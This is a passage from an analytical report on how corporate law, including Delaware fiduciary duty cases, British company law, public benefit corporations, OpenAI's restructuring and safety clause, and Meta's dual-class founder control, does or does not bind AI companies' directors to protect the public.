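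The court held in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by giving up further bids partly to protect the noteholders. Once they had decided to sell, their job was to get the best price for the shareholders. A board may consider other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Treating lenders well can help a continuing company borrow more cheaply later, but shareholders who are about to receive cash for their shares will not benefit from that.

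The rule could have serious consequences for a company with dangerous technology. Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion in cash and promises to keep the safety team, while another offers $52 billion and plans to disband it. If both offers are equally certain to go through, a board that has decided to sell must normally accept the $52 billion offer. The new owner could then undo years of careful decisions that the business judgment rule had protected.

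But a board doesn't have to sell. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of these disputes, allowed the directors of Airgas to keep blocking a takeover bid above the market price because they honestly believed the company was worth more in the long run. A controlling shareholder has even more freedom to refuse. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* discusses *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), in which the family controlling Katy Industries had offered the other shareholders $25.75 a share. A rival group then offered $27.80 a share for the whole company, and the family would not sell. The court declined to make the board issue new shares that would have let the rival group take over. A company can therefore keep its public commitments by staying independent, but only while the people who control it want to.

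### Craigslist and the meaning of "Inc."

The clearest Delaware ruling against an openly non-financial aim concerned craigslist, a classified advertising website that its managers ran largely as a community service. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and for apartment listings in New York. In 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for 28.4% of it. Half of the money went to a departing shareholder and the rest to Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, who owned the remaining shares.

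In 2007 eBay launched a site that competed with craigslist, as its agreement with Newmark and Buckmaster allowed. The two men responded with three measures. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its stake hard to sell as a single block. They staggered the board elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the right to match outside offers for their shares. eBay refused, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

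The two men defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, found instead that they had acted to punish eBay for competing and had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture increased profits. He also held that a policy of not maximising the company's economic value could not justify the plan, because directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the rights plan and the share offer.

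Despite its strong language, the ruling left Newmark and Buckmaster a great deal of freedom. Chandler reviewed the rights plan under a stricter test than the business judgment rule, because directors can use such plans to protect themselves. The directors had to show that they were responding reasonably to a real threat. He wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually help shareholders. He upheld the staggered board and did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings. The two men could keep running the site as they liked while they held a majority.

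They could not use the board's powers against a minority shareholder for a public purpose they admitted was not meant to make money. Chandler stressed that they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. If they had been the only shareholders, nobody could have objected. Founders who expect to put the public first therefore have good reason to settle the company's legal form and the rights of future investors before they take outside money.

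### The lawsuit that asked Meta to serve the whole economy

The Meta case tested whether the ordinary duty could require directors to protect the public's interests, rather than only allow it. James McRitchie, a well-known author of shareholder proposals, brought the case. He had the support of The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect the market as a whole (Ervine, 2024, *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific*). McRitchie argued that serving shareholders properly would require Meta to stop harming everyone else. He did not ask the court to put humanity ahead of shareholders.

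McRitchie's argument depended on Meta's shareholders being diversified, because harm to the economy could then cost them more on their other investments than they gained on Meta. In June 2023, institutional investors owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of those investors were broadly diversified. McRitchie challenged Meta's whole business model, including its choices on user safety, rather than any one decision.

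He also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg had most of his wealth in Meta, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 of its stock, so all of them gained when Meta prospered by harming the economy. If the court had agreed, the business judgment rule would not have applied, and the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair, which here meant showing that they had not harmed the economy. McRitchie suggested that the court could begin with a pilot programme for companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

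Meta's directors replied that they managed the company for its own shareholders because the law required it. Laster agreed that their duty was firm-specific, meaning that it covered only shareholders' interests as investors in Meta. No Delaware court had said so directly, but he showed that many rulings make sense only on that assumption. For example, Revlon's directors were not allowed to protect the company's notes, even though many noteholders were probably still shareholders.

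In takeover cases, courts often ask whether the shareholders of the company being sold received a fair price. An investor who owned equal stakes in the buyer and the seller would hardly care, since a higher price would only move money from one holding to the other, and would want to know whether the combined company would be worth more than the two separately. Laster found no Delaware decision that asked directors to look at a merger in this way. Courts also treat directors' large shareholdings as a reason to trust them, whereas under McRitchie's theory those holdings would be a conflict of interest. As a trial judge, Laster could not have changed the rule even if he had wanted to, because the Delaware Supreme Court's decisions depend on it.

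### Why the court would not use company law against externalities

Laster thought the strongest part of McRitchie's case was the claim that firm-specific duties encourage companies to harm outsiders. He called this "a serious concern" but said that state company law was the wrong tool for it. Delaware has about a million people and is one of fifty states where companies can incorporate. If it made directors answer for harm to the whole economy, companies that objected could incorporate elsewhere. Tesla soon showed how easily a large company can leave. About six weeks after the ruling, its shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas, after another Delaware judge had struck down Elon Musk's pay package.

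Laster preferred regulation, and cited Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had long argued that society should expect companies to seek profit and should pass strong laws to protect workers and the environment. But Laster noted in a footnote that Strine had become more sympathetic to reformers since leaving the bench. By 2021 Strine thought that economic elites were using corporate power to weaken the political process that was supposed to protect everyone else, so he found it natural that campaigners would turn to company law. This is a problem for the argument that the public should rely on regulation, because the firm-specific duty allows directors to spend company money on lawful lobbying against it. Strine still accepted that Delaware directors owe their duty to the shareholders of their own company, and he hoped that more companies would become public benefit corporations.

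### What a company could write into its certificate

Laster pointed out that companies persuaded by McRitchie could adopt his rule voluntarily, and he drafted clauses to show how. A purpose clause could limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense. If the directors went beyond it, a shareholder could ask a court to declare their actions void. Another clause could allow the company and its board to use their powers only to promote the welfare of diversified investors. A company could also change the duty itself by stating that directors owe it for the benefit of shareholders as diversified investors. Laster thought Delaware would probably accept this because its public benefit corporation law already lets a certificate of incorporation change what directors must consider.

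His examples all concern diversified investors, but similar wording could presumably direct a company to avoid catastrophic harm to the public. A new company can include such a clause from the start, but an existing one generally needs approval from its board and a majority of shareholder votes, so Meta could not adopt one without Zuckerberg's support.

### Whether directors may do what the court would not order

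*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* accepts that a court cannot force directors to consider diversified investors, but argues that boards are free to do so and already do. For instance, boards rarely buy unrelated businesses just to reduce risk, because investors can spread their risk more cheaply themselves. This restraint suits a pension fund that owns thousands of companies better than someone whose savings are all in one. Share prices also reflect what diversified investors will pay, so a board that tries to raise the price already serves them to some extent. If boards can consider these investors' attitude to risk, they should also be able to consider their wish to avoid a damaged economy.

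The article and Laster differ on how far this freedom extends. Laster says directors may consider other interests only as a means to the company's long-term value. According to the article, directors need not maximise profit when doing so would create externalities they want to avoid, as long as shareholders go along with the decision. The difference matters only when a board concedes that its restraint will never add to the company's value. The craigslist ruling suggests that such a concession is risky, although Chandler applied a stricter test. In most other cases, a board could satisfy both views by giving an honest business reason.

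The article treats shareholders' votes as the proper check on this freedom. That makes sense for a company with many diversified owners, who could remove directors for doing too much or too little. The check is much weaker where one person holds most of the votes. In 2022, for example, Meta's board opposed four shareholder proposals about the kinds of harm McRitchie described, and none could have passed against Zuckerberg's wishes.

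### Breaking the law for profit

Directors have wide discretion, but they may not break the law because it is profitable. Suppose a company could earn an extra $3 million by ignoring a safety rule that carries a $1 million fine. Some economically minded legal scholars, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, have argued that managers should treat the fine as a price and break such a rule when the gain is larger. Delaware courts reject this view. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Massey Energy* (2011) that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". A director who knowingly causes a company to seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, even if the shareholders end up richer.

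In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 workers at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by the coal company Massey. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, shareholders accused the directors and officers of failing to monitor mine safety. They also argued that the board had agreed to sell Massey to Alpha Natural Resources without getting full value for these legal claims. The judge, Strine, declined to block the sale.

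The case also shows that the rule may do little for the people harmed. The claims against the directors belonged to Massey, because in law the directors had wronged the company. After the merger, those claims would probably pass to Alpha, whose board could decide whether to pursue them. The miners' families could seek compensation under other laws, but they could not sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, left with about $12 million in severance. A federal jury later convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

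For a technology company, the rule gives safety laws more force. Once a legislature requires a precaution, directors who deliberately ignore it breach their duty to the company as well as the statute. They may also be liable if they make no serious effort to monitor compliance. But the rule adds nothing where no law exists. McRitchie complained that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to the rest of the economy. The claim failed because Meta's directors had no duty to prevent that damage.

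### Britain's duty to consider others

British law requires directors to consider outsiders while pursuing the company's success. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way the director honestly believes is most likely to promote that success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", the members usually being the shareholders. In doing so, the director must have regard to the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, and the effect on the community and the environment, among other things. Since 2019, large companies have also had to publish an annual statement of how their directors did this.

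A British board that released a dangerous product without ever considering the community would risk breaching its duty, even if the product made money. In Delaware, the same board would be at fault only if it had neglected a danger to the company or broken some other law. British directors who have considered the community can still decide in the shareholders' favour. As in Delaware, only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can enforce the duty.

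In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which held 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors, arguing that their plan for climate change was inadequate. The High Court refused to let the case proceed because the law leaves directors to decide how to weigh the many considerations involved. Section 172 also lets a company adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, and directors must then try to achieve those purposes. A British founder who wants directors to serve the public therefore has to write that purpose into the company's constitution, much as a founder in Delaware does.

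### What directors did when the law let them protect others

More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have passed "constituency statutes" that let directors consider employees, customers and communities, even when selling the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examines how directors used this freedom in more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms over two decades. Such buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so employees had reason to worry. The directors negotiated large gains for shareholders and often benefits for executives and themselves. They obtained very little for anyone else, and the few protections they secured were mostly too weak to matter.

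*Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), by the same three scholars, found a similar pattern in more than 100 large acquisitions during the pandemic, worth over $700 billion in total. The sellers' directors rarely negotiated payments for employees who might lose their jobs, even when observers expected layoffs. This is weaker evidence of directors' motives, because many of the companies were incorporated in Delaware, where the Revlon rule often requires a board to get the best price.

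Twitter is the most relevant example for a technology company. Its leaders had long said that it served public conversation as well as its shareholders. In 2022 they sold it to Elon Musk for about $44 billion. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo concluded in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2023) that the leaders bargained for shareholders and themselves but did nothing to protect employees or the company's stated mission. The directors would have found it hard to accept a lower price for the sake of the mission, because Twitter was a Delaware company and Musk was paying cash.

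Bebchuk and Tallarita also studied companies that were not for sale. In 2019 the Business Roundtable reversed its earlier position, and 181 chief executives signed a statement committing themselves to all their stakeholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Only one of the 48 that answered said its board had. Chief executives rarely change a company's basic aims without asking the board, so most of those who signed probably did not think they were changing those aims. In a later study of 128 companies that had signed, Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first.

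These findings are good evidence that permission alone does not lead directors to protect other people, but they come from company sales, when directors have less reason to treat people well than they do in a continuing business. A board selling a company will not have to deal with its employees or customers afterwards, and every protection may reduce the price. Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk (2016) found that companies in states that adopted constituency statutes later produced more patents, and more influential ones, than comparable companies elsewhere. This suggests that the statutes may have affected how companies operated, although more patents do not show that directors protected anyone from harm. Directors might also care more about preventing mass deaths than about severance pay, but these studies could not test that.

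The economist Colin Mayer replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita in *Shareholderism Versus Stakeholderism – a Misconceived Contradiction* (2020). Mayer wants each company to commit to a purpose of solving people's problems profitably, without profiting from causing new ones. The studies of sales are not evidence against that proposal, because the directors in them were permitted but not obliged to protect others. But a commitment would protect others better than permission does only if someone could enforce it, and the ordinary duty of directors gives nobody that power.

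## How a mission statement becomes binding, and how far it binds

A company can commit its directors to other people's interests by changing the documents that define their duties. Where it writes the commitment matters more than how strongly it words it, because a motto on a website doesn't change those duties. A provision in the certificate of incorporation does, and can even forbid directors to consider profit at all.

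### Mottos and published principles

When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders wrote "Don't be evil" in a letter to investors. They explained that a company that did good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long term, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Directors' ordinary duty already allows them to give up short-term gains for that reason. Google also put the motto in its code of conduct, and in 2021 three engineers it had fired sued, arguing that this made the motto part of their employment contracts. That argument might protect employees who refuse to do something wrong, but it would not give the public any rights or impose a new duty on directors.

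Meta's stated mission of connecting people has no more legal force than Google's motto. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Meta and Google's AI division simply as for-profit companies.

OpenAI went further in 2018, when it published a page of principles called the OpenAI Charter. (This is not its certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers also call a charter.) OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

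Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can constrain anyone. In 2018, though, the sentence described OpenAI's legal position fairly well. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without shareholders, and a nonprofit's directors must serve its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The sentence is much less accurate for the company that now runs OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

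The Charter gained some legal weight in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI must have the new company publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will follow in pursuing its mission. Delaware obtained a similar commitment. If OpenAI openly abandoned those principles, either state could object that it had broken its commitment. But *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that the Charter's promise to stop competing would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

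OpenAI has since published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission and lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as guiding principles. The list omits the Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty and its promise to stop competing, and Altman wrote that the company expects to update its positions as it learns more. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Neither text changes directors' duties, but the Charter carries more legal weight because two states relied on it when they let the restructuring go ahead.

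### What a public benefit corporation must do

Founders who want to change directors' duties can choose the PBC form when they incorporate, or convert the company later. Under section 361 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC follows ordinary company law except where the subchapter sets a different rule. Section 362 requires its certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders as such. The law's examples range from artistic to technological. Anthropic's stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...".

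Section 365 then requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The duty to affected people matters most to outsiders because it applies whatever benefit the company has chosen. A PBC founded to support opera would still have to consider people its factory might poison. It would also have to consider strangers on other continents, whom most lists of stakeholders leave out, if its conduct could seriously harm them.

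The law protects directors who try to strike this balance. They satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares is not by itself a conflict, unless it would be one in an ordinary company. Many certificates include a clause that excuses directors from damages, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests, the failure counts as neither under that clause. Founders who want directors to be personally liable for such a failure can write a stricter rule into the certificate.

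These protections give directors a freedom they would not have in an ordinary company. A PBC's board can hold back a product for humanity's sake and record that reason in its minutes. If the company is for sale, the board could probably also accept a slightly lower offer from a bidder who promises to keep the safety team, arguing that this strikes the better balance. No Delaware court has yet defined what the balance requires, so accepting the lower offer would carry some legal risk.

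### Why balancing does not put the mission first

Anthropic describes the PBC form as giving its board "legal latitude" to weigh externalities alongside shareholders' interests, for instance when it decides whether to deploy an AI system. The law requires directors to balance these interests but lets them choose how much each one counts. Fried and Reiter show in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that directors could weigh the three interests equally, which would give profit a third of the total, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each.

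Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School worry mainly that investors in such a company have little protection. The public has little protection either, because the same directors could give profit 80% of the weight and the other two interests 10% each. A board would clearly breach the duty if it refused to consider the public, and might breach it if its decision were irrational. Otherwise, a board can comply whether it usually favours profit or the mission.

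Defenders of the PBC form can reply that fixed weights would be worse. Nobody can decide in advance how much profit a company should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster, and a rigid formula would fail when the technology changed. This is a reasonable defence of leaving the matter to judgment, but it makes the choice of directors crucial. In most PBCs the shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Anthropic judged that the form permits its directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so, so it created a trust with power to elect some of the board.

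In 2025, while OpenAI was planning its restructuring, Not For Private Gain, a letter from advocates to the attorneys general, warned that the directors of the proposed public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. The agreement that governed OpenAI's earlier for-profit business did put the mission first.

### OpenAI's exclusive safety clause

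The attorneys general obtained a clause that partly answers that objection. Paragraph 8 of the California agreement says the new company's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission on certain questions, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The agreement bases the clause on section 141 of Delaware's company law, which lets a certificate change the board's powers. Laster relied on the same kind of flexibility when he drafted clauses for companies that wanted to serve diversified investors.

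The certificate also provides that directors who obey the clause have satisfied their fiduciary duties, and that neither they nor the company's officers are liable for complying or for helping others to comply. If the board stopped a release because it was unsafe, shareholders could not recover billions of dollars in losses by arguing that the directors should have given more weight to profit.

This goes well beyond the usual PBC duty because it requires directors to disregard profit, rather than only allowing them to. But it is narrower than OpenAI's previous arrangement, which put the mission first in every decision. The directors now balance the mission against the other two interests whenever safety and security are not at stake. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company's profits may also conflict with the public's interests.

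Even where it applies, the clause does not require directors to choose the safest option. They must serve the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and they may sincerely believe that an early release would do that by speeding up medical research, or that OpenAI can influence how AGI develops only if it stays ahead. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and staying there costs a great deal of money. A director could therefore argue that revenue from a release matters because it pays for the mission, without counting shareholders' returns for their own sake. This gives OpenAI's directors a reason to describe profitable decisions as good for humanity, much as directors of an ordinary company have a reason to describe public-spirited decisions as good business.

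### What counts as safety and security

The clause covers "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", which the agreement does not define. These include every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, but it is unclear which other decisions the clause covers.

Whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is plainly a safety issue. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as whether to campaign against a proposed safety law, sign a contract with the military, or adopt a chatbot design that keeps users talking longer and may harm vulnerable ones. Budgets are harder still, because if OpenAI can use a billion dollars' worth of computing power either for safety research or for a new product, the choice affects both safety and profit. A single decision can also have two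 parts. The board might delay a model for three months of testing and then choose a launch date that beats a rival's, even though another month would have allowed more tests.

Fried and Reiter think that many AI projects involve safety issues and that directors will therefore often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. But OpenAI could read the phrase narrowly and treat most decisions as ordinary business with some safety aspects. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that the company had not publicly explained its reading. The group's own reading covers decisions about how the company tests and supervises unreleased models, and how quickly it resumes training after an accident. That seems right, since a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. But the agreement does not say who should classify a disputed decision, so the first judgment will usually fall to OpenAI's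 own executives and directors, who can avoid the strict rule by deciding that it does not apply.

### One release under four kinds of commitment

The release example from the start of the report shows how much the choice of document matters. With a 1% chance of an accident, releasing the product is worth $1.5 billion to shareholders and costs everyone else $3.5 billion on average. Suppose the directors accept these figures and have no conflict of interest.

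| Form of the commitment | May they release for profit? | May they hold back purely for outsiders' sake? |
|---|---|---|
| Motto of an ordinary company | Yes | No |
| Published charter that no binding document adopts | Yes | No |
| PBC purpose | Yes, after weighing the harm | Yes |
| Exclusive clause covering safety | No | Yes |

The directors of an ordinary company with only a motto could still hold the product back for an honest business reason. A published charter would not change their duty, but it would give them a stronger business reason for restraint, because customers and staff might leave a company that broke a public promise. The company might also face claims that it had misled investors or customers if it advertised the charter while ignoring it.

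In a public benefit corporation, the decision depends on whether the directors value a dollar of other people's losses at more or less than about 43 cents of shareholder gain. A court would probably accept either decision if the directors had studied the risk.

Under an exclusive clause, the directors must ignore the shareholders' gain. They would then count only the $3.5 billion loss and have to hold the product back, unless they thought releasing it would advance the mission in some other way. They could release it if they honestly put the chance of an accident below about 0.22%, because customers would then gain more than the victims lost after compensation.

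Here the clause is stricter than a standard that counts everyone equally. Shareholders are part of humanity, and if their gains count too, releasing the product does more good than harm whenever the chance of an accident is below 0.6%. At 0.4%, for example, the release would have a net benefit of $1 billion overall but a net loss of $800 million for people other than shareholders. The clause rules out some worthwhile releases, but it also removes directors' most obvious reason to underestimate danger. That tradeoff may be justified when the possible harm is very large and the estimates are poor.

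### What benefit corporations report and how they behave

Under section 366, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI company could report how many students used its model and leave out how often the model helped someone commit fraud. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although the company's certificate or bylaws may.

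OpenAI's agreements with the two states are stricter because they require a public report every year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that the company had not yet published its first report, which was not due until late October.

Evidence from other states suggests that companies often neglect even a clear duty to report. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports that state laws required from benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten companies had complied. Most of those companies were young and small, and the laws were new, so a large AI company with a legal department would probably do better. Producing a report is also a low standard, because a company can do it without treating the public well.

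In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the stated purposes of the most economically important PBCs and found most of them too vague and aspirational to have legal significance or reliably check the companies. Anthropic's purpose could be criticized for the same reason, since people disagree widely about what "responsible" development of AI involves. Davidoff Solomon also found, with Michael Dorff and James Hicks, that venture capital investors had put substantial money into PBCs. Those investors may have cared about the missions, but they may also have expected the form to cost them little.

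Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form can slip into "greenwashing completely". Patagonia is one of the most admired PBCs, so Curtis has no obvious reason to disparage the form. The research supports his concern about vague purposes and weak reporting. It does not establish whether PBCs cause less harm than similar ordinary companies. That would be hard to measure because founders who choose the form probably cared more about the public to begin with.

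### Dropping the status or changing the mission

A PBC can become an ordinary company by removing the public benefit from its certificate. Delaware used to require the support of two-thirds of a company's shares for this, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes. Delaware repealed the two-thirds requirement in 2020, when it also made it easier for existing companies to become PBCs. Approval by the board and a majority of the votes is now enough unless the certificate requires more. The duty therefore gives outsiders little protection if directors and shareholders agree to remove it. OpenAI faces a stronger barrier because it can't change its stated mission without written approval from the nonprofit, which must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

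Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing the change, according to the Future of Life Institute, which drew on work by a legal advocacy group. xAI had incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and become a benefit corporation the following month, with the purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". When it sued OpenAI in November 2024, it still described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again in May 2025. The Institute itself missed the change and still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in its July 2025 safety index.

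OpenAI's change of wording attracted more attention, although its legal effect is less clear. American nonprofits describe their missions in annual tax filings, and the tax authority can use these descriptions when deciding whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption. The programmer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024, and Fortune (2026) counted six changes of wording in the nine filings. An earlier version described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim noted in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the 2024 filing, which came out in November 2025, no longer includes the word "safely". It gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

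The omission of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI reduced its legal obligations on safety. The new wording closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also left the word out of that sentence. OpenAI had also just accepted the exclusive safety clause, which has far more legal force than a description in a tax filing. The statement of purpose in the new company's certificate mentions safety only in providing that the company "may" support efforts to develop and distribute AGI safely.

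The phrase about financial return has gone too, reflecting a wider shift towards investors' interests. Under its original certificate, OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. When it first took money from investors in 2019, it capped their returns, but the 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Directors of the business must now weigh shareholders' financial interests in every decision that the safety clause does not cover.

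## What founder control protects and what it does not

The people who elect a company's directors largely decide how those directors use the freedom its governing documents give them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg makes that choice alone, because he has more than 60% of the votes despite owning less than a seventh of the company. Founder control could serve the public, because investors cannot force the founder to chase profit, but it could also do harm, because nobody else in the company can stop a founder who is wrong or self-interested.

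### How a minority stake becomes a majority of the votes

Most large companies give every share one vote. A company with dual-class shares issues at least two kinds, usually one-vote shares for the public and ten-vote shares for founders and other early owners. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder keeps 10 of them, each with ten votes. The founder has 100 votes and the owners of the other 90 shares have 90, so the founder wins every ordinary vote with a tenth of the company. A founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes each, has a majority when *ks* > 1 − *s*, which means

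*s* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9% of the company. With twenty, less than 5% is enough.

According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the company had about 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares in April 2026, which together carried 5,620 million votes. Zuckerberg controlled nearly all the ten-vote shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the equity. Meta's ten-vote shares normally become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, but Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his holding, and still have a majority of the votes.

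Founders who want to sell more than that can create shares with no votes at all. Google's shareholders approved such a class in June 2012, which the Associated Press (2012) reported would keep the co-founders in control. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, went further in 2017 and sold the public only non-voting shares.

### Google's argument for control

In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors in 2004 that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly targets. They said they would fund a project with a 10% chance of earning $1 billion. Such a project is worth $100 million on average, so it would be a good investment at a cost of $50 million, but managers who answer to impatient shareholders might not dare to try it because it would probably fail. Page, Brin and their chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have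 37.6% of the votes after the share sale, and Google's executives and directors as a group would have 61.4%.

Most of this argument concerns shareholders' long-term returns, which the founders acknowledged they had a duty to advance. They also claimed that the public would benefit, because Google had "a responsibility to the world" to provide unbiased information and its dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met." They pointed to the owners of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, whose similar share structures had protected serious reporting from swings in quarterly profit.

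Two of those three newspapers have since changed hands. The Bancroft family agreed to sell Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, to Rupert Murdoch's News Corp in 2007, and the Graham family's company sold the *Washington Post* to Jeff Bezos in 2013. Control had let both families refuse buyers for decades, but it did not oblige them to keep refusing. The power to refuse is still valuable. Twitter had no controlling founder when Elon Musk made his offer, and its directors accepted it. A founder with most of the votes could have kept the company independent and its stated mission intact.

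Page and Brin acknowledged that new investors would have little influence over strategy, that some people might expect the founders to benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense, and that some studies had found lower share prices at dual-class companies. But they offered the public no way to hold them to their responsibility to the world.

### Whose money a controlling founder spends

Zuckerberg held a 13.6% stake in Meta when Laster ruled. If a safety measure cost Meta $10 billion, a stake of that size would mean he bore about $1.4 billion of the cost and the other shareholders bore about $8.6 billion.

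A founder who wants to protect the public can therefore do so mostly with other people's money. Suppose the measure would prevent $20 billion of harm to users. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their shareholdings, so they would support the measure only if they valued preventing a dollar of harm at 50 cents of profit or more. A controlling founder might instead feel responsible for all of the harm, because nobody else had the power to prevent it. That founder would weigh a personal cost of $1.4 billion against the full $20 billion, and would support the measure even if they valued preventing a dollar of harm at only about 7 cents.

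Founder control also protects mistakes and vanity projects. A $10 billion project that makes the founder famous but earns nothing also costs the founder only $1.4 billion. Zuckerberg has spent heavily on ventures that many investors doubt. Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's $117.7 billion of costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. In October 2025, investors worried about AI spending sold Meta's shares, and its market value fell by $214 billion, according to a shareholder proposal in the proxy statement. These ventures may prove to be the kind of long-term investment that Google's founders wanted to be free to make. But a founder can use that freedom for ambition as easily as for safety, and still has billions of dollars of personal wealth at stake in any decision that would reduce profit.

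### Who can overrule Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman. The board's eleven other nominees in 2026 all count as independent under stock exchange rules. The board defends the share structure by citing their independence and the long-term focus that founder control allows. It also says it oversees management's work on young users' safety. But Zuckerberg's votes alone decide who sits on the board, so directors can persuade him but risk losing their seats if they defy him.

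The results of the annual meeting in May 2026, in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), make this unusually clear. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended, about 55% of the other votes went against John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor. Elkann kept his seat. On the same assumption, several shareholder proposals that failed had the support of most other voters:

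| Shareholder proposal | Support among votes other than Zuckerberg's |
|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 87% |
| Give every share one vote | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 65% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 33% |
| Assess the data protection risks of AI chatbots | 21% |
| Report on human rights safeguards | 14% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 11% |

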